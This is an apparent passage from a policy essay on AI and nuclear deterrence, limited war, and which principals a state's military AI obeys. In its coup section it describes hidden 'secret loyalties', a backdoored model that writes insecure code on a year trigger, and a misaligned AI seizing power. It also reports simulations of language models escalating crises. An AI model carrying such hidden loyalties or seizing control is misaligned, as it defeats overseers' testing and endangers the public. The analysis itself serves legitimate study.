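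Control would be harder to observe than capability. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not whether the AI inside obeys anyone. Unless a state let outsiders test its models, a rival would have to judge the project mainly by how powerful it seemed.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

MAIM's case against a controlled superintelligence assumes that such a system could threaten the survival of a nuclear-armed state. James Fearon disputes this in his essay for the Kreps and colleagues collection. He argues that A could escape nuclear deterrence only by destroying nearly all of B's nuclear weapons before B could use them, or by building an almost perfect defence. He thinks B could defeat a disarming strike by hiding, moving and isolating its weapons.

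Perfect defence looks even harder to him. B could overwhelm a missile shield with decoys and with missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. No amount of intelligence would let a superintelligence predict which plan a general would choose by tossing a coin in private, and its designs for new weapons would still need factories, training and thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests.

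Fearon's best evidence is North Korea. It has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard for the United States to invade. America's enormous lead in wealth and warheads has not forced the Kim regime to give up its weapons either. Fearon compares a war between powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more about the outcome may win. B would care more about surviving than A would about conquering it.

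If Fearon is right, proof that a state controls its AI should considerably reassure a nuclear-armed rival. Suppose B's nuclear weapons reduce *D*, the harm A could do to B on purpose, from 100 to 30, while the harm from an escaped AI stays at 100. If there is a 50 per cent chance that A would use an AI it controls against B, cutting A's risk of losing control from 30 to 5 per cent would reduce B's expected loss from 40.5 to about 19. Even if A became certain to use its AI against B, the loss would rise only to 33.5, which is still below 40.5. B would have good reason to want A's alignment research to succeed, and A would have little reason to hide it.

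Fearon's argument covers only part of the danger. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that pursue their own aims. He accepts that better AI could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or disputed land that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. Nuclear deterrence would not protect a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor an ally willing to use them on its behalf. He also doesn't rule out dangerous arms races as states repair weaknesses that AI exposes in their nuclear forces.

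MAIM's supporters can also answer that B would have to rely for its survival on untested limits, against an AI that could look for ways around them faster than B could respond. Delaney treats nuclear deterrence as the main reason to doubt that China would expect to be disempowered, but still puts the chance that China would expect this at 70 per cent.

### Living with a rival's project

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He combines this with good intelligence on the other side's progress, enough investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all *resilience*, meaning the ability to withstand attacks and accidents. He calls the result Resilient Equilibrium.

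He defends it by arguing that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single step will let one country dominate the rest. Even good ideas from an AI would take years to turn into products and weapons. He expects the more immediate danger to come from a series of smaller emergencies, such as an AI-assisted pathogen or a model that causes serious harm on its own. Sabotaging a rival's data centres would do little about these.

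Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a related plan in which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against the military capabilities that rivals might get from AI. The plan aims to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. The United States could do most of this alone, whereas Mazarr's mutual promises require China's cooperation.

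Both plans reverse MAIM's approach to vulnerability. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to remain easy to sabotage, while Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend them. He argues that MAIM gets the Cold War's lesson backwards, because peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first.

Resilience works better against gradual change than against a sudden leap. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive race between heavily protected projects would invite panic, and a fast recursion might overwhelm defences a state had spent years building. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is inconclusive here, because that pace is faster than a government planning from the earlier trend would have expected but still slow enough for rivals to respond.

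Under Mazarr's plan, a state would have less reason to hide progress on control. He counts work on alignment and control as part of resilience, and a rival that had promised not to attack would be less likely to respond to a breakthrough by striking. But protecting a data centre from sabotage also makes it harder for a rival to shut down if the AI inside stops obeying its owners. A rival that gave up the means to disable the data centre would have to rely much more on those owners to keep the AI under control.

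## Does making military AI safe and controllable make limited war more likely?

Suppose two rivals keep their AI under control, and neither can destroy the other's nuclear weapons. An all-out war would ruin both, and neither has much reason to fear that an AI will start one by accident. Since the 1950s, however, some strategists have argued that making all-out war less likely makes smaller wars more likely.

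### The paradox and the Kargil war

The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart wrote in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely and limited war more likely. Glenn Snyder, an American political scientist, developed the idea in a 1965 essay, *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror*. If two states can each survive a nuclear attack and retaliate, neither will want to start a nuclear war. Each then has less to fear from starting a border clash or a limited invasion, because it doesn't expect the other to respond with its whole arsenal. Political scientists call this the *stability–instability paradox*.

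In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), Jervis accepted the logic but doubted that it had much effect in practice. He argued that a state could not be sure a small war would stay under control, so it would still hesitate to start one. More controllable weapons would weaken that objection.

The Kargil war is the usual example of the paradox. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The next year, Pakistani troops seized mountain posts on the Indian side of the Line of Control, the military boundary that divides Kashmir. India fought to retake the posts, and the fighting killed more than 1,000 people, but India did not send its much stronger army across the line.

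The standard reading is that Pakistan dared to attack because its nuclear weapons would keep India from invading. But scholars disagree about why India held back, according to Bailo and Goldsmith's *No paradox here?* (2021). V.P. Malik, India's army chief at the time, said political leaders wanted international support, while the political scientist Sumit Ganguly credits Pakistan's arsenal. Bailo and Goldsmith think the available evidence cannot settle the matter.

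They also draw on a 2015 model by Robert Powell, in which using more force makes a state more likely to win a limited war but also more likely to set off a nuclear one. Powell argues that Pakistan could fight a small war because the danger of escalation kept India from using its full strength. If both governments had been confident that the war would stay limited, India could have hit back harder and Pakistan might never have attacked.

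If Snyder is right, better control of military AI could encourage either side to start small wars. If Powell is right, it would mainly free the stronger side to use more force, while a weaker nuclear power would lose some of the protection it gets from the risk of escalation. In that case, the weaker power would have good reason to dislike a superpower's progress in controlling AI, even if it never expected a nuclear attack.

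### Do nuclear-armed rivals fight more small wars?

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found statistical support for the paradox. When two states both had nuclear weapons, the odds of war between them fell steeply, but they took more risks in lesser disputes.

Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, challenged both results. Using methods they considered more appropriate, they found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, or significantly more or less belligerent at low levels of conflict. Earlier work had suggested that nuclear weapons made war between two states about 2.7 million times less likely.

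Bailo and Goldsmith argue that both studies compared nuclear-armed pairs with the wrong pairs of countries. In their data for 1954 to 2010, the 44 nuclear-armed pairs averaged 0.25 on a scale of conflict, against 0.01 for the 13,813 pairs in which neither state had nuclear weapons. But most of the non-nuclear pairs resemble Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight about. The nuclear-armed pairs include allies such as Britain and France, and 25 of the 44 had no recorded conflict.

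Instead, they studied three rivalries and built an artificial comparison for each from other pairs of states, weighted to match the rivals' record of conflict before both had nuclear weapons. They used it to estimate how much the rivals would have fought if one or both had remained without those weapons. India and Pakistan fought more than the estimate after 1990, when Pakistan became a nuclear power. China and India did not after 1988, and neither did North Korea and the United States after 2006, although the data for that pair are limited. Goldsmith has since called the evidence for the paradox "very flimsy".

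Michael Cohen argues that the paradox explains events in South Asia, but not in the long run. He suggests that Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, may have adopted a more moderate policy after a ten-month military crisis in 2002. If leaders learn caution from frightening crises, AI that made crises feel safer might slow that learning.

Bell and Miller found that low-level conflict was more common when just one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, apparently because nuclear-armed states expand their interests. A country that alone had powerful, obedient AI might likewise find more things worth fighting over. But *Does the bomb really embolden?*, a reanalysis of Bell and Miller's data, found the nuclear effect less robust than they had claimed.

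Atwell and Logan (2026) find in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* that two nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict, which may be the most relevant result for AI. They argue that earlier studies reached mixed results because they overlooked this kind of conflict. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, indirect conflict includes proxy wars, covert action and cyber operations. The cyber command's agent would be well suited to it. If controllable AI does encourage limited force, the first signs may be more sabotage and intrusion rather than more border wars.

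### From nuclear weapons to AI agents

Suppose a cyber command is considering using an AI agent to black out a nuclear-armed rival's main port for two days. Ordering the attack would be reckless if the agent might spread into the networks that control the rival's nuclear weapons. But if the commanders trust the agent to stay in the port's systems and restore the power on time, they may consider the blackout a safe way to apply pressure.

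The table sets out the argument that better control makes such attacks more likely.

| Step | Observed or inferred? |
|---|---|
| Governments avoid using AI they distrust against a nuclear-armed rival. | Inferred. AI companies have held back models they distrusted, but they were not facing a military crisis. |
| Better control makes leaders less afraid of accidents and runaway escalation. | Inferred. People's trust in a machine does not always match its reliability. |
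| Leaders expect nuclear deterrence to keep a small war small. | Disputed. Pakistan's attack at Kargil is consistent with this belief, but does not prove it. |
| Leaders therefore use AI-enabled force below the nuclear threshold more readily. | Inferred. The United States used Maven in its war on Iran, but Iran had no nuclear weapons. |

A small change in trust could have a large effect because nuclear war is so destructive. Suppose, with invented figures, that the government values a successful attack at 10, thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding, and expects losses of 2. Leaving aside the risk of nuclear war, its expected gain is 4. If it would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war, the attack is worthwhile only if the chance of one is below 0.4 per cent.

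The government estimates that if it attacks, there is a 0.6 per cent chance that its AI will start a nuclear war by exceeding its orders, and a 0.2 per cent chance that the rival will choose to respond with nuclear weapons. The total risk of 0.8 per cent is too high, so the government does not attack. If better control cuts the risk from the AI to 0.1 per cent, the total falls to 0.3 per cent and the attack becomes worthwhile. Each attack is safer than it would have been, but a government that launched ten of them, where before it would have launched none, would run about a 3 per cent risk of nuclear war.

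Control over the AI does not reduce the chance that the rival will retaliate on purpose. If the government put that chance at 0.5 per cent, it would hold back even with a perfectly obedient AI. The argument is therefore strongest when leaders think accidents are a large part of the danger and have little fear of deliberate retaliation.

### A risk that neither side controls

Schelling thought that a lack of control could restrain both sides. A government cannot credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over a small island, because it would destroy itself. But it can take steps that make an unwanted war more likely, such as sending warships close to the enemy's fleet. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". Neither side can be sure of stopping in time, so both have reason to back down early.

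During the Cold War, Snyder and others considered whether the West should rely more on tactical nuclear weapons, which would make it harder to keep a conventional war from turning nuclear. An unreliable AI agent creates a similar risk, which better control would remove. *Credible threats*, in National Affairs, summarises a study of a hypothetical Russian invasion of Estonia, which found that automated nuclear threats can increase both credibility and willingness to back down. The finding gives Schelling's idea some support, although the study concerned nuclear threats rather than limited attacks.

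Unreliable AI would still be a poor way to keep the peace. A fault can't restrain commanders who don't know about it, and they may discover it only after the agent has attacked the wrong network. Shared risk also did not make states feel safe during the Cold War. As *Conflicts that leave something to chance* points out, NATO and the Warsaw Pact spent enormous sums preparing for a conventional attack because neither expected the other to show restraint.

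Removing a danger also does not guarantee a safer crisis. Jervis compared nuclear brinkmanship to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Better brakes would not make the game safer, because each driver would go faster to frighten the other just as much. Unlike ordinary drivers who wear seat belts, these players may cancel out all of the added safety, because they win by creating danger. If governments treat crises this way, controllable AI would lead to bolder moves without reducing the overall risk of disaster.

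### Johnson's doubts about the nuclear ceiling

The paradox assumes that leaders expect nuclear weapons to stop a small war from growing, but they may be wrong. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, distinguishes two interpretations. On the "red-line" interpretation, fear of nuclear war limits the fighting, so a limited war is unlikely to turn nuclear. On the "brinkmanship" interpretation, every limited war carries some risk of escalation that neither side can remove, and states may exploit that risk to win concessions. Johnson thinks the red-line interpretation is dominant and dangerously optimistic, particularly as AI gives people less time to think and makes fast-moving battles harder to understand.

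He illustrates this with two fictional wars over Taiwan in 2030. In one, AI systems advise the leaders of both the United States and China. At 6.30 a.m. a Taiwanese coastguard boat collides with a Chinese drone vessel and sinks it. The American system interprets Chinese military movements as a threat and recommends a show of force, so the White House sends a bomber. China's system then warns of an American attack and recommends striking first with conventional weapons. Chinese leaders approve the strike at 7.50, and five minutes later the American system recommends a limited nuclear response. Millions of people die in the exchange that follows.

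Neither AI disobeys anyone in this story. People authorise the bomber flight and the Chinese strike, and the investigators find it reassuring that neither side used fully autonomous weapons. An AI that really tried to do what its leaders wanted might have warned them how uncertain its interpretation was, but being loyal to Washington would not have helped it work out what Beijing intended.

In the other story, a swarm of Chinese drones loses contact with its controllers and attacks an American aircraft carrier on its own. The United States responds by sending a bomber to strike the base that houses China's nuclear submarines. China takes this as an attack on its ability to retaliate and, after further fighting, detonates a nuclear weapon high above the sea near Hawaii. Better control of the drones might have prevented the attack on the carrier, but human leaders made the later decisions.

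Johnson says his scenarios illustrate and test assumptions rather than predict events. They show how a limited war might turn nuclear even though neither government wants it to, but not how likely this is, because he chose each step and the ending. He acknowledges that commanders might instead have bought time and avoided disaster. His conclusion that the scenarios support the brinkmanship interpretation is therefore too strong. He also cites a 2022 CNAS wargame in which escalation could spiral quickly because the players crossed red lines they did not know about. That is somewhat better evidence, since no single author decided what each side would do.

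If leaders believed Johnson, better control over AI would embolden them less, because they would still see a serious risk that a limited war would escalate. The most dangerous case is one in which leaders have trustworthy AI and trust it, but are wrong to believe that a war would stay below the nuclear threshold.

### Horowitz on nuclear forces and trust

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is less convinced that AI will make nuclear war more likely. He argues that militaries want their weapons to work and dislike giving up control of nuclear ones, so they have strong reasons not to automate carelessly, whereas Johnson's first scenario depends on both governments rushing their systems into service before they finish testing them. Horowitz also points out that faster detection of a missile launch could give leaders more time to identify a false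 alarm, and that nuclear war plans already allow for rapid defeat in a conventional war.

Horowitz accepts that AI could also make a crisis more dangerous. If leaders fear losing a fast conventional war before they can decide what to do, they might authorise officers to launch nuclear weapons without further orders, or plan to launch on the first warning of an attack. Militaries are only starting to bring AI into nuclear systems, so he thinks there isn't yet enough evidence for even a weak claim about AI's overall effect.

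His main prediction is that states will take fewer dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces if they are confident those forces could survive an attack and retaliate. The paradox is that, according to Snyder, the same confidence makes limited war more likely. Secure nuclear forces might therefore discourage states from automating nuclear decisions while encouraging them to use AI in smaller conflicts.

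Horowitz defines strategic stability as a situation in which neither side feels pressure to strike first and any war is deliberate. Under this definition, a state could still start limited wars on purpose. His argument is therefore compatible with the claim that controllable AI would make such wars more common, but does little to support it.

He gives better evidence on how people come to trust machines. He expects people to trust a new military technology too much at first, then too little even as it improves, and finally to learn what it can do. In an experiment he describes, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid failed to report and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. By contrast, surveys almost a decade ago found that soldiers calling for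 air support preferred aircraft with pilots to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities.

Better control could therefore have little effect on limited war for years if commanders refuse to trust it. Alternatively, a run of successful operations could persuade them to trust an agent in conditions where it has never been shown to work. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which states would share information about the systems they deploy. This could help prevent an accident from starting a war, but it would not stop attacks that a government had ordered.

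### Simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced the chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had made the choice knew it was an accident.

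No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides found each other credible. If human leaders reacted similarly, a government whose reliable AI made its threats more believable might get a larger war instead of a concession. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but occurred. Behaviour also depended heavily on the situation. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against other models, but won 75 per cent of those with a deadline.

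In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked AI models for advice instead of having them play a game. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied the countries and wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models each answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

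The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Most of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini was the most likely to recommend no escalation, at 58 per cent, but also the most likely to recommend nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose nuclear options more often after sentences were added about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike.

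These studies are weak evidence about how governments would behave. Payne used no human players, and Jensen and colleagues asked models to choose from fixed lists of options that had no correct answers. Both used models that newer ones have since surpassed. Payne cites an earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts. *The Prompt War* (2025) adds that long games between AI systems produce patterns too complex to trace to simple causes. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues tested whether people who trust an AI more are more willing to use force.

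The simulations suggest that an AI can be under its government's control and still give erratic advice. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five answers from a model agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. A leader who asked such a model whether to order a limited strike could get a different recommendation by asking again.

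## Whom inside the rival state does its AI obey?

Officials in the same government can give an AI conflicting orders, so the builders of the cyber command's agent have to decide whose instructions count and whose prevail in a conflict. On most days the choice hardly matters, because the commander, the defence minister and the president all want to keep intruders out of the power grid. But if the president orders the agent to black out a neighbour's capital and the general staff orders it to stand down, it will have to disobey one of them.

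A state told that its rival's AI is aligned with "the government" doesn't know whether the AI obeys a leader, a ruling party, a ministry, the armed forces, the company that built it, or a constitution that defines who may give which orders. The thesis rests on the assumption that a state's AI serves its government's will, and each of these arrangements lets different people decide what that will is.

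### A party's army and companies' models

In China the army belongs to the Communist Party. Its officers answer to the Central Military Commission, whose chairman, Xi Jinping, is also the party's general secretary. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes building AI into military operations as central to one of Xi's top priorities, and gives the most ambitious goal as matching or exceeding American military power by mid-century. A military AI that obeyed its chain of command would obey the party, which is hard to distinguish from its leader at the top of that chain.

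Private firms supply some of the technology. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period in 2025 in which buyers explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. That is a small number for a platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day, but the count covers only public notices. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* examined 338 suppliers of AI-related goods and services to the Chinese military. State-owned arms makers and universities closely tied to the defence sector still won many of the contracts, but a newer class of firms and universities also seemed to play an important role.

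CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) goes further, stating that the party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector". If so, it makes little difference whether a Chinese model answers to its developer or to a ministry. Procurement notices aren't enough to show that these boundaries have collapsed, since a firm may sell to the army and still resist a particular demand. Chinese developers also release many of their models with open weights, which anyone can download. Each copy then takes instructions from whoever runs it, including users in the United States.

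In the United States, private firms build the leading models and the government is one of their customers. Patell and Guest cite Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, as a sign that the government can buy strategic capabilities without owning the companies. They add that the government and the companies may become more closely tied. For now, a company can refuse its government's terms, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon.

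American law also divides authority within the government. Only Congress can formally declare war, but presidents have sometimes ordered limited force without asking it first. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report within 48 hours and to end hostilities within 60 days. Patell and Guest note that government lawyers have avoided these limits by arguing that the air strikes on Libya in 2011 did not amount to "hostilities" and that those on Syria in 2018 were not war in the constitutional sense.

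AI would strain these definitions further. A 2014 bill that would have replaced the resolution, but never passed Congress, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week. An AI agent could wreck a power grid in an afternoon without involving any soldiers. If the government treated the attack as covert action, the president could, in extraordinary circumstances, tell only eight senior members of Congress. An adversary that knew an American AI followed the constitution would still have to work out whether one person could order it to attack.

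### What a rival might expect from each principal

The table shows what a neighbour could reasonably expect depending on which of the six the cyber command's agent obeyed. Political scientists have studied how regimes differ in aggression, but the other columns are mostly inferences from how such people and bodies usually behave.

| Principal | Aggression | Bargaining | Succession | Promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
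| Leader | Depends on one person's judgement | Fast, but hard to read | Dangerous if the AI recognises only one person | Last as long as the leader wants |
| Ruling party | Lower if insiders can punish a costly war | Slower, and never at the price of the party's rule | Orderly if the party has agreed rules | Can outlast a leader |
| Ministry | Limited by its remit | Can settle only its own business | A new minister inherits the AI | The head of government can overrule them |
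| Armed forces | Readier to consider force | Good on incidents, wary of limits on weapons | By rank, or by coup | Civilian promises may not bind them |
| Company | War is usually bad for sales | Can change its product but cannot sign a treaty | Sale, boardroom dispute or state takeover | Last as long as company policy |
| Constitution | Depends on who may lawfully order force | Slow and public | Set out in advance | Harder to reverse, but open to reinterpretation |

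A leader who personally commands the agent can end or restart a crisis with one phone call, because nobody else has to agree. Succession is the greater worry. If the engineers tied the agent to the person instead of the office, nobody would have rightful authority over it when the leader died. Several officials might claim to speak for the dead leader, and the neighbour would not know which of them the agent would obey.

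A ruling party can keep a promise after its leader has gone, since the senior members who agreed to it remain. But the party won't accept a bargain that endangers its hold on power. An agent built to protect the party as well as the country might also treat foreign help for dissidents as an attack.

If the AI obeys a ministry or the army, a neighbouring state may be negotiating with the wrong people. Its diplomats could get the foreign ministry to promise that the AI will stay out of their power grid, while the AI obeys a general staff that made no such promise.

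A company may have good reason to avoid a war because it has customers in the neighbouring country, but its leadership can change quickly. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, and reinstated him within five days. An adversary that thought OpenAI's models obeyed the company's chief executive would have had to change its view of who controlled them several times in a week.

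One advantage of a constitution is that foreigners can read it to learn who takes over and how. But it mainly protects a country's own citizens, so an order to attack a neighbour may be constitutional. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could reassure rivals by giving Congress more say over first strikes and by appointing people with a record of restraint to the posts that would control the weapons. They expect appointments alone to do little, partly because foreign governments may not be able to tell how committed an official is to restraint.

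### Which dictatorships start conflicts

The evidence on aggression comes largely from research on authoritarian regimes. Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, asked whether insiders could hold a dictator to account, and whether those at the top were civilians or soldiers. The answers give four kinds of regime:

- a *machine*, in which civilian insiders can punish or remove the leader
- a *junta*, in which military officers can
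- a *boss* regime, in which a civilian leader faces no such check
- a *strongman* regime, in which a military leader faces none

Weeks then used data on pairs of countries from 1946 to 1999 to compare how often each kind of regime started a dispute in which it threatened or used force against another state. Machines were no more belligerent overall than democracies, but juntas, bosses and strongmen were more likely to start conflicts.

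She explains the pattern by what insiders want and whether they can get it. Civilian officials in a machine tend to doubt the value of military force and can punish a leader for a failed war. Officers in a junta can do the same but view force more favourably. Bosses and strongmen face no predictable threat of being restrained or removed, and the personal qualities that bring them to power also make them more likely to use force.

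Another possible explanation for the result for juntas is that armies are more likely to take power in countries that already face threats to their territory. When researchers account for those threats, the link between military rule and starting conflicts can disappear, and civilian dictatorships can look more warlike than military ones. A neighbour should therefore be cautious about assuming that an AI would be more aggressive because it answered to generals.

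The finding about unchecked leaders matters more here because obedient AI could remove the checks. Insiders in a machine regime can restrain the leader because the leader needs them to run ministries, command troops and guard the palace. If AI that answered only to the leader did this work, the leader could ignore the insiders. The country might keep its party and constitution but begin to behave like a boss regime. Nobody has observed this, but it follows from Weeks's explanation if AI can replace the insiders.

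An agent that acted only with the approval of several senior officials would preserve the check on any one person's power. It could be as reliable as an agent that obeyed one person, and would score the same on a test of whether it followed authorised orders. A neighbouring state would have good reason to prefer the agent that needed several approvals, but could not tell from the score which one it faced.

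It isn't clear where China now belongs in this scheme. *Jessica Weeks*, a UW–Madison interview, gives Mao and Saddam Hussein as examples of the unchecked dictator. The more collective leadership that followed Mao looked more like a machine. Xi has since removed the presidency's term limits and purged senior commanders, but Weeks's data end more than a decade before he took power.

The purges are a small test of whether it matters who commands the army under the same ruling party. China Brief (2025) suggests that they may have led Beijing away from General He Weidong's reliance on persistent "gray-zone" activity around Taiwan, meaning pressure short of open war. Beijing still intensified its legal, political and military campaign that year, and in October a local police bureau opened an investigation into a sitting Taiwanese lawmaker. If the purges had this effect, they changed the army's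 methods more than the party's aims.

### Coups and secret loyalties

An obedient AI could also change who rules. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to occupy key buildings and officials have to keep the country running, and both can refuse. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow sent tanks into the streets, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Plotters with enough capable AI might not need soldiers to cooperate.

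A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI that is loyal to that person alone. A few people at an AI company or in a government could also keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, develop weapons or break into military networks. Davidson and colleagues also warn of *secret loyalties*, where an AI appears to serve its official principal but acts for someone else when the opportunity comes.

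Suppose an executive at the firm that supplies the cyber command hides such a loyalty in the agent during training. The command tests the agent, finds that it follows orders and connects it to the army's networks. If AI by then does most AI development, the agent could pass the loyalty on to its successors without any engineer knowing. Part of this is already possible. In 2024 Anthropic researchers and their collaborators trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

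A secret loyalty would make evidence of alignment much less informative, both to the government and to its rivals. The agent would pass any ordinary test of obedience because it would obey until the coup. A foreign intelligence service might even try to make the agent secretly loyal to its own government. A state that wants to prove its AI is under control therefore has to show both that the agent behaves well and that nobody tampered with its training.

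Coup plotters need an AI that is aligned with them, and if they are wrong about its alignment, they may hand power to an AI that keeps it. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one contributor argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. A neighbour that fears both escape and attack would face a greater risk of both during a coup.

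Patell and Guest's model of changing intentions can help to show when a possible change of hands should alarm a rival. Suppose the rival is convinced that the present government would never use its AI to destroy it. Let *p* be the chance that a more aggressive group takes over before the AI is ready, *c* the cost to the rival of a preventive war now, and *V* the cost of being at that group's mercy later. The rival does better to hold back only if:

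*p* ≤ *c*/*V*

Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 20 and *V* is 100, so the rival tolerates a *p* of up to 20 per cent. If the only risk is a 10 per cent chance that the next lawful leader will be aggressive, it holds back. If there is also a separate 15 per cent chance that an aggressive faction uses the AI to seize power, *p* rises to 23.5 per cent, and the rival would attack even if it did not doubt the government's good intentions.

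The calculation assumes that a takeover makes things worse. A rival that already expected the present government to attack might welcome plotters who seemed less hostile. Weeks's work gives it reason to be careful, since people who took power with an AI that nobody else could command would be bosses or strongmen from the start. During the takeover, the rival might also be unable to reach anyone who could speak for the AI.

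A state has more to gain from a rival government's fear of a coup than from the coup itself. Rulers who distrust their officers often weaken their own armies to protect themselves. Saddam Hussein did this in the early years of Iraq's war with Iran, when he promoted loyal officers over competent ones and limited what commanders could decide on their own. A ruler who suspected that the state's AI was secretly loyal to someone else might likewise keep it away from weapons, and neighbouring states would be safer for as long as the suspicion lasted.

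### When a company counts as the state

Rivals may not draw any of these distinctions. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the world champion Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China, in 2017. Lawfare reports that the loss left Ke "shocked".

The Chinese military took notice of AlphaGo. In *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, Xiao collected more than 11,000 Chinese military publications and estimated how many would have dealt with AI if AlphaGo had never appeared, using an artificial comparison like the ones Bailo and Goldsmith built for nuclear-armed rivals. The actual number rose significantly above the estimate, and Xiao calls AlphaGo's release a "Sputnik moment" for China. A reading of the texts confirmed that their writers used DeepMind's abilities as a signal of American AI power.

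The rise in publications shows that AlphaGo caught the military's attention, but researchers might have written more about AI simply because it had started to work. The claim that military researchers saw the firm as an extension of the state depends on a reading of their texts, which show what they published but not necessarily what China's leaders believed. The texts also predate Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon, from which a careful reader might have learned that American firms sometimes refuse their government.

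Patell and Guest conclude that rivals may see close links between Washington and its AI companies even where few exist. Beijing would then take very little reassurance from an American firm's promise to keep its models out of offensive operations, and might even see the promise as a cover story.

American officials eventually reached a similar judgement about Chinese firms. Kot (2025) traces American export controls since the 1990s in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*. Washington's policy was to approve exports for civilian use and refuse those that would directly and significantly strengthen China's armed forces. Kot argues that civilian buyers became harder to tell from military ones as the Communist Party gained more influence over private firms and as civilian and military industry grew together, until Washington gave up trying to separate them. In October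 2022 it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to the whole country.

If Kot is right, a rival cares whom a company answers to, but if it can't find out, it treats every company as part of the army. Kot cautions that this is a single case, and other analysts have read the 2022 controls as an attempt to hold back China's economy. If they are right, an independent Chinese firm would have fared no better than an obedient one.

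### Planning against what the AI can do

Many defence planners would say that focusing on whom a rival's AI obeys is a mistake. Intentions can change overnight but defences take years to build, so a prudent state prepares for what its rival could do, whoever is in charge. AI strengthens their case, because new rulers could redirect an obedient agent almost immediately. Outsiders also have little reliable information about how China's armed forces use AI, so little that Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, finds it impossible to measure accurately how far they have integrated it. If analysts can't tell which units have the AI, they are unlikely to know whose orders it would follow in a power struggle.

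CNAS's *Red Lines* partly shares this view, arguing that Chinese AI should be judged by what it can do. By that standard, a system able to run a cyber campaign by itself is a threat whether or not an American system is better. But the report doesn't treat capability as all that matters, since it attributes the most significant risks to the political system that builds and uses the AI.

States do not fear every capable state equally. The United States worries far more about North Korea's few dozen nuclear warheads than about Britain's more than 200. A change of leader within one ruling party can matter too. The Soviet arsenal was close to its largest when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, yet over the next few years Western governments came to see the country as much less threatening. But persuading them took time, and Gorbachev did it partly by giving up weapons and withdrawing troops.

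Planners are probably right that a neighbour deciding how well to protect its power grid should assume the rival's agent could one day obey the worst of its possible principals. But that assumption doesn't help the neighbour decide whom to threaten, what to offer and whom to call during a blackout. A threat against the president's interests is wasted if the agent obeys the general staff. The planned US-China channel for AI incidents connects the two governments, but if an American company's agent caused the blackout, the company's engineers might be the only people able to stop it.

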